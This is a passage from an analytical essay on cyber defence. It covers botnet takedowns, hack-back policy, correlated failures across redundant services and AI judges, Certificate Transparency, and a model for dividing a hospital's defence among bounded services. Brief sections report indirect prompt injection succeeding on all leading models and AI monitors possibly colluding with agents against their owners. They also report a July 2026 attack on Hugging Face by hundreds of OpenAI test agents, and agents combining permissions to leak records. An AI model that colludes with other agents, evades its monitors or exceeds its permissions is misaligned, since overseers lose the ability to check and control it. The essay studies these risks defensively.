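| Lumma | May 2025 | Infrastructure growing again within weeks |
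| DanaBot | May 2025 | Back after six months |

The first two recoveries were connected. Security companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's core servers, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) of the security firm Check Point, but the botnet survived. A year later, TrickBot's operators helped Emotet's operators by installing new copies of Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). A million machines had been cleaned, but the people who knew how to infect them were still active.

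SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* reports that Microsoft and the police seized 2,300 domains used by Lumma, malware that steals passwords. Trend Micro (2025) found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly, then returned to its usual level in June and July. CERT-EU recorded the return of DanaBot, another malware program.

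These cases probably make takedowns look worse than they are, because botnets that stay down don't make the news. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it measures a whole market, the websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest sites, about half of those operating. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains.

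Of the 48 services hit by the December seizures, 25 returned, typically within a day. All of those hit in May returned, typically within two days. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. The December seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for at most about six weeks. The May seizures had almost no effect on attacks.

The December operation prevented at most as many attacks as the market normally produces in about one to two and a half weeks. This may be an overestimate, because the number of attacks often drops around Christmas anyway. Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare the takedown, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

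A much less intrusive measure may have worked for longer. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for these services that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and appeared to halt the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Advertising may deter teenagers who attack rivals in online games but is unlikely to work on ransomware gangs.

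Takedowns also don't fix the weaknesses that let the malware in. Millions of computers were still infected with Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders redirected its traffic. In early 2026, several new botnets copied the methods of one called Kimwolf and competed for the same vulnerable devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Removing one operator may therefore leave more machines for its rivals.

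A short interruption can still be valuable, though six weeks of relief is worth less if nobody uses it to make repairs. The hospital with 2,000 Coreflood infections needed only enough time to clean its computers.

### Should victims be allowed to hack back?

Hack-back is when a victim or private defender enters an attacker's systems without authorisation. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not retaliation by victims. A hospital may block an attacker's address and study the malware on its own machines, but it may not log in to the attacker's server to delete the hospital's stolen records, even if the attacker left the password behind.

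Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill in 2017, and Graves reintroduced it in 2019. It would have given victims of cyberattacks a defence against criminal charges if they entered someone else's computer to identify an attacker, interrupt an attack or destroy their own stolen files. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and anyone they harmed could still have sued them. The bill never got out of committee.

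Supporters of hack-back point out that police can handle only a fraction of cybercrime. The Sality botnet operated for 23 years, and police had been working on it since 2017. Companies such as CrowdStrike and Sekoia often understand a botnet better than the police do, and it seems wasteful to make them wait for the police.

They also argue that victims need to act quickly. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant, while a thief can copy a hospital's records in minutes. But the hospital can usually stop the copying just as quickly by disconnecting its own machine. After the theft, deleting the records from one server achieves little if the thief has another copy.

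The need for speed is a more convincing argument for hack-back in a DDoS attack, because a hospital that disconnects itself causes the outage the attacker wanted. But hack-back is also most likely to hurt bystanders in these attacks, since the traffic may come from thousands of infected computers belonging to other people.

The same problem arises with malware. Gootloader spread through hacked websites, and Emotet's distribution servers typically belonged to people who did not know their machines were being used. A hospital that struck back at the server that infected it might destroy a local florist's website. If private defenders identified the right owner 95% of the time and disabled 200 servers, they would hit about ten innocent owners. Attackers could also leave false clues to provoke a strike on a competitor.

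Police make mistakes too, and they often rely on evidence from the same companies. But they have to justify an operation to a judge beforehand, and they can ask a provider for records of who rents a server. An automated defender would need such checks even more, because it could mistake a bystander for the attacker, much as one AI model mistook a real company for part of its exercise.

Some attackers work for governments, so a private counterattack can become a diplomatic problem. If an American company damaged a Chinese intelligence server, China might blame the United States and retaliate against someone other than the company. The company would benefit from striking back while other people bore much of the risk.

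Letters of marque, the commissions that once allowed private ships to attack a country's enemies, would make the government's responsibility explicit. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president commission private parties against foreign cybercriminals, with each posting a bond to guarantee that it follows the terms. This would add capacity and could exclude reckless companies. But if a florist in another country has a server wrongly deleted, the bond helps only if the florist can claim it in court. Privateers traditionally had to bring captured ships before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful, but a court would find it harder to review the deletion of a server.

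Google has been more cautious. In August 2025 it announced a unit to disrupt attackers by means it called legal and ethical, which need not involve breaking into anyone's computer. In July 2026 it and the FBI took down NetNut, a network that attackers used to relay their traffic (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

Japan has given new powers to the state instead. Its active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025 and due to take effect in stages by 2027, lets the government analyse technical data from some international communications. Police and the armed forces may enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They generally need advance approval from an independent commission, though in urgent cases they can act first and report afterwards. The law lets Japan respond quickly without private retaliation,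 but another country may not accept a Japanese commission's approval as permission to enter its computers. Use of the urgent exception also needs monitoring, because almost every cyber attack can be described as urgent.

US policy in 2026 encourages companies to do more but doesn't clearly define how much. The U.S. Department of Justice presented the Sality operation, in which companies helped disrupt hostile networks, as an example of "Shape Adversary Behavior", the first pillar of President Trump's cyber strategy. A strategy can't amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a company that acts alone still risks prosecution.

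If the main problem is a shortage of skilled police, governments can let companies do technical work under a court order. The Internet Systems Consortium did this in 2011, using servers that could send only one command. A general licence to hack back would also add capacity, but it would let the company decide whom to attack and whether the attack had succeeded.

### Where divided authority failed

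Most takedowns already divide the work among several parties. A company finds the botnet, a court authorises the operation, registries redirect the domains, police or a contractor send any commands, and internet providers warn the victims. In the PlugX case, Sekoia knew how to delete the malware, but governments decided whether to do it, and the American authorities had to ask judges repeatedly to renew permission.

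The No-IP seizure also had several participants, but they all relied on Microsoft's account, much as Bybit's signers all relied on one web page. The judge had no independent estimate of how many customers would be affected, and the registries carried out the order. EFF says that under federal rules, a restraining order issued after hearing only one side could not bind the registries, which were neither parties to the case nor working with No-IP. If a registry had raised this objection, the court might have had to reconsider the order.

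Dividing the work also leaves gaps between the participants. The FBI's authority over the Exchange servers covered only the web shells, and only the owners could install the patch. That limit was sensible, but the remaining owners had already failed to act on several warnings. Someone needed to be assigned to check a few weeks later which servers were still vulnerable and call their owners.

A trial run might have prevented most of the harm to No-IP's customers. If the hostnames were spread evenly across the 23 domains, moving one domain first would have cut off about 220,000 hostnames instead of five million. But it would also have warned the criminals, who could have moved elsewhere before Microsoft took the rest. The court could have avoided warning them by ordering No-IP to keep the case secret and provide its traffic figures. An independent engineer could then have tested whether Microsoft's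 servers could handle that traffic before the court approved the transfer. No-IP handled billions of queries a day, and even one billion a day is more than 11,000 a second.

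## Do separate defensive services fail separately?

The No-IP seizure involved a company, a court and several registries, but none of them caught a bad estimate from Microsoft. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes supposedly separate components fail together. Dividing a defence among separate services protects a hospital only if no single cause can make them all fail.

The arithmetic of approvals shows how much this matters. Three approvers who each wrongly approve 1% of bad requests let through about 0.03% under a 2-of-3 rule, if their errors are independent. Now let *p* be each approver's error rate and *s* the share of those errors that all three make together, perhaps because they read the same misleading screen. The rule then fails about

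*s* × *p* + 3 × ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

of the time. The first term is the chance of a joint error, and the second is roughly the chance that two separate errors coincide. If *p* is 1% and *s* is one in ten, the total is 0.1% + 0.024%, or about 0.12%, which is four times the independent rate.

Extra approvers shrink only the second term. A 3-of-5 rule fails about 0.001% of the time if errors are independent, but 0.1% of the time if all five approvers share one in ten of their errors. Even a hundred approvers would not get the hospital below 0.1%, so it would do better to find out why they make the same mistakes.

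### Programmers who worked alone

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a popular idea about reliable software. If several people write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, the vote should hide any one person's mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

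Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

Differences in how hard attacks are to detect can alone make separate services miss the same attacks more often than they would by chance. Suppose two detection services from unrelated companies each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. Now suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and each service misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%.

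Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the general rule, from an older model by Eckhardt and Lee, to AI security tools. If *a* and *b* are the chances that each service misses a given attack, the share of attacks that both miss is

mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance is positive when the same attacks are hard for both services, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all attacks arrive by email and half use stolen passwords. One service misses 19% of the email attacks and 1% of the others, and the second service does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss only 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to choose services with different strengths, although *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that experimental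 evidence for forced diversity is scarce. Small differences probably won't be enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the missile experiment in which five AI coding systems, running 23 models between them, wrote the program in three languages. Failures coincided among the 48 versions that passed the entry tests on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if errors were independent. Many versions made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

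Voting still reduced failures. Across all possible trios of programs, a trio failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But at the 95th percentile the count fell only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

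### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A hospital might have one company's model judge its security alerts and another company's model check those judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this extra agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but an attacker would also look for inputs that mislead every model. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

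Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

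which is about 1.4 here. The majority was wrong 6.7% of the time, only a little better than the average judge's 8%. Three independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 1.8% of the time.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

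Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no vote among the models could have solved any of those problems.

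*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers' planted instructions worked on all 13 leading models, and some attacks carried over from one model family to another. These results are not encouraging, though models might still differ more when they look for intruders than when they answer exam questions.

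### Where separate services meet

Services that make different mistakes can still stop together if they depend on the same equipment. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned about this when Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. A spare computer protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but a worm can exploit the same flaw in both computers unless the spare is a different kind. The trade association that published the warning was not neutral, as it had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case. But the CrowdStrike update of 2024 fitted the argument well, because it crashed Windows machines and left Macs and Linux machines running.

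Suppose a hospital buys detection, response and logging from three companies. The three services may still meet at several layers.

| Layer | How one failure could reach all three services |
|---|---|
| Base model | All three products use the same model, which misses an attack or goes offline |
| Cloud | One provider's fault stops all their servers |
| Identity provider | Staff can't log in to any of them, or an intruder can log in to all of them |
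| Update channel | One management tool installs a harmful change in all three |
| Written policy | All three follow a list of critical machines that omits the drug pumps |

Different base models may not be enough to keep the first layer separate. As Ghanem points out, vendors train on much of the same public code and text, so someone who poisoned that material could affect several of their models at once.

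Customers often can't see these dependencies. On 12 June 2025, Google's systems copied a policy record with blank fields around the world within seconds, and the record crashed the program that checks requests to Google Cloud. Cloudflare sells a service called Access that controls employees' logins. Access relied on a Cloudflare data store that relied partly on another company's cloud, which news reports identified as Google's. According to Cloudflare, every new login that needed an identity check failed during the disruption, which lasted almost two and a half hours. Staff at a hospital that had chosen Cloudflare to avoid depending on Google would still have been locked out.

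These layers can account for most of the risk that the services fail together, even if each layer is much more reliable than the services that depend on it. If three services are each down 1% of the time, independently, all three will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If all three also depend on the first four layers in the table, and each layer is down 0.1% of the time, they will be down together for about 35 hours a year.

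### Can extra guards reduce security?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the material less secure. Part of his argument concerns shared faults, including the risk that a guard is the threat. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. If each of 50 administrators has a 0.1% chance of working for an intruder, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The danger is greatest when any one administrator can act alone. Adding a person whose approval is required, but is never enough by itself, helps an intruder much less.

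Sagan also worried that guards might shirk because each expects another to notice the thief. One careful analyst who misses 1% of attacks catches more attacks than two who rely on each other and each miss 15%. Even if the two analysts' errors were independent, 2.25% of attacks would get past both.

Overconfidence is probably the greater danger for an AI defence. Suppose a hospital replaces its single approver with a 2-of-3 rule and expects wrong approvals to fall from 1% to 0.03%, so it lets its agent act on 20 times as many machines. It estimates that expected damage will still fall by 40%. But if the approvers make one in ten of their errors together, the true rate is 0.12%, and expected damage rises to about two and a half times its original level.

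None of this shows that backups usually make systems less safe. An airliner with two engines is safer than one with a single engine, partly because engineers work hard to keep one fault from stopping both. Sagan's argument is mainly about how people behave when they know they have a backup. Having a second language model check the first one's work probably won't make the first model less thorough, but it may lead the staff who supervise both models to shirk.

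### Could separate AI services collude?

The joint failures described so far were unintentional, but AI systems might also cooperate against their owners. For example, a monitor could agree to overlook what an agent had done. Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent this. Reviewers and red teams are useful only if they are independent of what they check, and he expects an economy of many task-focused AI services to supply independent ones naturally.

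His detailed argument concerns superintelligent systems that answer questions and might lie. A lie succeeds only if every system that could expose it stays quiet. That is easier when there are few systems, they resemble each other, they deal with each other repeatedly in full view, and a partial conspiracy is enough. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and information, having some look for faults in the others' answers, starting each one without memories of earlier cases, and ensuring that any one critic can disrupt the deception.

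The evidence on correlated models weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. If ten critics each have an independent, even chance of exposing a lie, all ten will miss about one lie in a thousand. But if one lie in 20 falls in a blind spot they all share, they will miss at least 5% of lies, however honest they are. Models with the same blind spots don't necessarily have the same aims, so these results are better evidence of joint error than of collusion. Still, Drexler himself lists similarity among the things that make collusion easier.

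The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI test agents is more direct evidence. Hundreds of agents took part, so large numbers alone did not protect against it. This is consistent with Drexler's account, because the agents came from one developer, could communicate repeatedly and did not need every agent to take part.

His remedies are harder to apply to a hospital's defence than to a system that answers questions. An agent that follows an intruder for three days needs to remember what happened on the first two. Services that each receive only part of the evidence may miss how the parts connect. And if one critic's objection can stop any action, an intruder who takes control of a single critic can block every action the defence tries to take.

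### Which differences are worth paying for?

Using different vendors is little proof that two services fail independently, so the hospital should test whether its services miss the same attacks. Ghanem suggests a ratio for AI that checks another AI's code, and it is easy to adapt to two detectors. The hospital runs the second service on the attacks that the first one missed, then divides the second service's miss rate on those attacks by its miss rate on all attacks. The ratio would be 1 if the services failed independently. In the earlier example, the second service missed 32.5% of the attacks that the first had missed, against 10% of all attacks, so the ratio was 3.25. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever either vendor changes its model.

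Such tests can expose a bad pair more easily than certify an excellent one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. To be 95% confident that two services together miss fewer than one attack in a million, the hospital would need to run about three million varied test attacks without a joint miss.

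*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a way to choose which models to test. Tieman and Markou measured how similar the writing of 38 models was by compressing their texts together, since texts with common patterns then take up less space. On separate exams, the pairs of models with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the texts meant predicted almost nothing by themselves. The relationship is modest and may not be causal, so the method can produce a shortlist but doesn't replace the test.

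Adding weaker models to a group of AI judges makes the group more independent but can make it less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger group was right 91.5% of the time, whereas GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting without the others were right 93.3% of the time. The larger group did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

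A different kind of check may help more than another model. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks every command to the drug pumps, doesn't share a language model's blind spots. A person can notice that the rule is wrong if they form a view before they see the AI's verdict. Otherwise they may adopt the AI's mistake.

Cost has always limited this sort of diversity. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of *N* independent versions of a program at about *N* times that of one. AI has made writing the programs much cheaper, but the hospital still has to patch each product and train its staff to use it.

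A second product also gives attackers a second set of flaws. Suppose any one product has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year. With one product everywhere, the hospital has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. With two independent products on half the machines each, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. Using two products therefore helps keep some wards open, but it makes theft of patient records more likely if both halves hold a full copy, because a thief needs to break into only one.

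The hospital also has to decide what happens when two services disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus that used two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long, because the aircraft could land safely without it. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. A hospital can likewise disconnect an ordinary laptop when the services disagree, but it has no similarly safe fallback for the server that runs intensive care.

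## How could a defence be divided into bounded services?

Somebody still has to combine the separately failing services a hospital has chosen into a working defence. The web already has a defence like this for certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check that it has reached a hospital's real website and not a thief's copy. Separate organisations issue the certificates, record them publicly, search the records for mistakes and enforce the rules, though Google does some of each.

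### DigiNotar

A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name and signs the certificate. Browsers accept the certificate if its signature leads back to an authority on a built-in list. However, any authority can sign for any name. Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the web has hundreds of top-level authorities and that each is a single point of failure.

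Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012) reconstructs an attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder entered its outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and created the first rogue certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers.

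DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and kept quiet. It missed one for google.com, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The public found out only in late August, seven weeks after the first rogue certificate was issued. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a user in Iran had posted on a forum about a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt.

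### How Certificate Transparency works

Google had no way to know that a Dutch company had signed a certificate in its name. In 2013 several of its employees published a remedy, Certificate Transparency, which works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which promises to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours.
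3. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate without enough receipts. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate lasts, from at least two log operators.
5. Monitors download the logs and alert a website's owner when a certificate for its name appears.

A log hashes each certificate, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it signs. If the log's operator changed an old certificate, the final hash would change, and a monitor could detect this by comparing the new hash with an earlier one. Each doubling of the log adds one level of pairs, so it takes only about 30 hashes to prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one.

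This system would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder from getting receipts, because anybody can submit a certificate to a log. But Google could have found the certificate within about a day.

In September 2015, Google learned that Symantec, then the largest certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. The certificate had turned up in the logs, SecurityWeek reported. Symantec said it was only a test and found 23 such certificates in its first audit. But *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate, and in 2017 announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

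### What the logs miss

The logs reveal a bad certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if somebody looks. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website names. Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor, but it missed the certificates for about 18 months. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says this happened because the company's alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, were too numerous for staff to review, and had therefore not been switched on for all its domains. Outsiders noticed the certificates, and Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports before acting on a third.

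Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The discovery was partly luck, because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. Browsers require a receipt showing that a certificate was logged, but most programs that look up website names don't.

An authority can also hide a certificate with the help of two dishonest log operators, who issue receipts and then leave the certificate out of their logs. The major browsers trust only seven or eight operators. Chrome partly addresses this by sending a random selection of the certificates that consenting users encounter to a monitor at Google, which checks that the logs contain them. Suppose each user who receives a rogue certificate has a one in 10,000 chance of sending it to Google. Google would almost certainly catch an attack on 300,000 people, but it would miss an attack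 on ten people 99.9% of the time. Random checks therefore protect a population much better than they protect a few dissidents. Google could also ignore what its monitor finds, and Treitz notes that outsiders couldn't tell if it did.

Browser makers hold most of the power in this system. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) reports that the platforms of Apple, Google and Microsoft account for about 90% of browser use. In 2019, at the forum where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, Google proposed a shorter maximum lifetime for certificates. All seven participating browser makers voted for it, but only 35% of the authorities did, so it failed. Apple imposed a 13-month limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed.

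Grindal and colleagues argue that this power is fairly benign because browser makers want people to trust the web, gain nothing by excluding authorities arbitrarily, and would lose users if they blocked too many websites. Google phased out Symantec over several versions of Chrome because Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Small authorities have less protection. In a May 2025 notice, also titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after repeated compliance failures. Google also issues certificates itself, so it has more of a stake in these decisions than the argument suggests.

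### An illustration: twenty hospitals and one supplier

Hospitals could divide a defence against intruders in a similar way. The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A company maintains the scanners in twenty hospitals and connects to them through a gateway server in each. An intruder takes over the company's support account and, at 02:00, starts sending AI agents through the gateways. The agents enter another hospital every three minutes. The table shows how the hospitals have divided their defence and how much time each part loses compared with one integrated system.

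| Component | Controller | Powers | What a captor could do | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in each hospital | The hospital | Observe and judge its own traffic | Hide an intrusion in one hospital, or report a false one | None |
| Correlator | A non-profit owned by the hospitals | Compare derived signals and send warnings | Suppress warnings, or close every gateway for an hour | 4 minutes |
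| Responder in each hospital | The hospital, using a different vendor | Isolate up to 50 machines for an hour each | Disrupt one hospital, or leave it unprotected | 1 minute |
| Quorum | Three of five separate organisations | Approve wider or irreversible actions | Disconnect or erase machines in every hospital | 25 minutes |
| Record keeper | A national audit office | Store hashes of all signals, warnings and commands | Delete or withhold records | None |
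| Update board | People elected by the hospitals | Approve new versions, but not write them | Block repairs, or approve a vendor's malicious version | None during the attack |

Two minutes after the agents enter a hospital, its detector notices the support account opening files it has never opened before. This also happens innocently in 1% of half-hours, so no hospital would disconnect its scanners on this evidence alone. The detector sends the correlator the type of oddity, the account's name and the hash of the program it ran, but no traffic or patient records. (If a count were enough, secure aggregation could hide which hospital it came from.)

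The correlator sends a warning when three hospitals report the same oddity within half an hour. The agents enter the third hospital at 02:06, its detector flags them at 02:08, and the correlator warns everyone at 02:09. An integrated system could compare the agents' exact commands and might identify the attack after two hospitals, at 02:05. The correlator has less detail, so it needs a report from a third hospital. If harmless oddities occur independently, a threshold of three gives a false warning about once every three weeks, while a threshold of two would give nearly six a week.

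A responder may close the supplier's gateway on an alert from the correlator alone, but it needs a signal from its own hospital's detector to isolate any other machine. By 02:10 all twenty gateways are closed, and the agents have entered four hospitals. An integrated system would have acted five minutes earlier, at 02:05, and limited them to two.

The gateways will reopen at 03:10 unless somebody decides to keep them closed. The quorum takes until 02:35 to agree to keep the supplier disconnected and erase the infected machines. An integrated system would not have waited, but most of this delay is harmless because the responders have already isolated every machine the detectors flagged. Only the machines the detectors missed can do more damage. If the approvers don't answer in time, each hospital's duty manager can keep that hospital's gateway closed. If the warning was false, the scanners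 reconnect after an hour and nobody has erased anything.

Each component also sends the record keeper a hash of everything it does and gets a signed receipt. The hospitals keep the details, which investigators can check against the hashes for tampering. Unlike DigiNotar's intruder, someone who takes over a hospital's servers can't rewrite this record. The responders act without waiting for a receipt, so the record keeper doesn't slow them down.

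How well the divided system compares with an integrated one depends on the speed of the attack. If the agents entered all twenty hospitals at 02:00, every detector would report at 02:02 and every gateway would close by 02:04, only two minutes later than with an integrated system. But if they entered one hospital a week, the correlator would never receive three reports in half an hour. An integrated system with months of raw traffic might still find the pattern. The hospitals could have the correlator store hashes for a year, which would help unless the intruder changed programs each time.

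### Does the coordinator become the new centre?

The correlator can't act on any machine itself, but twenty hospitals act on its findings. Google's list of approved logs has a similar kind of influence. Google publishes it for Chrome, but other applications have come to depend on it too, as DeBlasio explains in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*. Google gained this influence without being given authority over those applications, because their developers found it easier to copy a good list than to write one.

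Google has given up some of its power over which certificates Chrome accepts. Until 2022, Chrome required every certificate to have a receipt from one of Google's own logs. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that receipts from two different operators would be enough, but Google still decides which operators count. It is now developing a quantum-resistant certificate that is publicly recorded as part of being issued. To help launch it, Google plans to invite only operators that had a usable log in Chrome before February 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK. Choosing experienced operators is sensible for a service that has to be reliable, but it also favours organisations that Google has already approved.

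The hospitals can reduce their dependence by sending the same signals to two correlators with different owners. An intruder would then have to capture both to suppress a warning, but could send a false one by capturing either. That is acceptable when a false warning means an hour without remote maintenance. The correlators should also run different software, so that one flaw doesn't make both fail. Chrome once took a similar precaution by requiring at least one receipt from an older type of log, in case the newer, less tested ones failed together. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the rule.

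A captured correlator could also warn only some of the hospitals, which would be harder to notice. A dishonest log can similarly show different contents to different readers. Treitz finds that monitors can catch such a log if browsers pass on the signed hashes they have received, and hospitals could compare their warnings in the same way. Treitz also suggests that monitors issue signed receipts, so that they can't later deny having seen something. If the correlator issued a receipt for every signal, the hospitals could at least prove afterwards that it had ignored three reports.

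These measures make it easier to catch a bad coordinator, but the hospitals also need to be able to leave it. They should own the signal format so that they can send signals to another correlator without replacing their detectors.

### When harmless permissions combine

Least privilege limits each agent's permissions separately, so two agents can still do together what neither could do alone. For example, if one AI agent is allowed to read patient records and write summaries, and another is allowed to read the summaries and send email outside the hospital, together they can leak information from the records.

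Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to check for such combinations. It places every resource in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0. For two different resources, let *D* be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between an action on one and an action on the other is

*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>,

where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two. Suppose the group of twenty hospitals is at depth 0, each hospital at depth 1 and each department at depth 2. If *F* is 1.75, the distance is 0.875 between machines in different hospitals, about 0.22 between departments of one hospital, and about 0.05 within a department.

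Two agents *U* and *V* meet if *U* can write something that *V* can read, or if they can exchange messages. When they meet through a shared resource, *U*'s influence on *V* is the largest distance between anything *U* can write to and anything *V* can read. When they exchange messages, the calculation covers all of both agents' actions. If the influence reaches a threshold θ, Parisel draws an arrow from *U* to *V*. *U*'s effective autonomy, *E*(*U*), consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

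A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No two actions in any agent's *E*(*U*) are more than a chosen distance τ apart.
2. The organisation has explicitly allowed every arrow.
3. No two agents can collude.

Two agents can collude, in Parisel's sense, if any of the following is true:

- *U* approves *V*'s access and can also influence *V*, so it could both suggest an action and approve it.
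- *U* approves *V*'s access and *V* can influence *U*, so *V* could manipulate the decision.
- *U* can influence *V*, and *E*(*U*) and *E*(*V*) include actions in two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as patient records and outside email.

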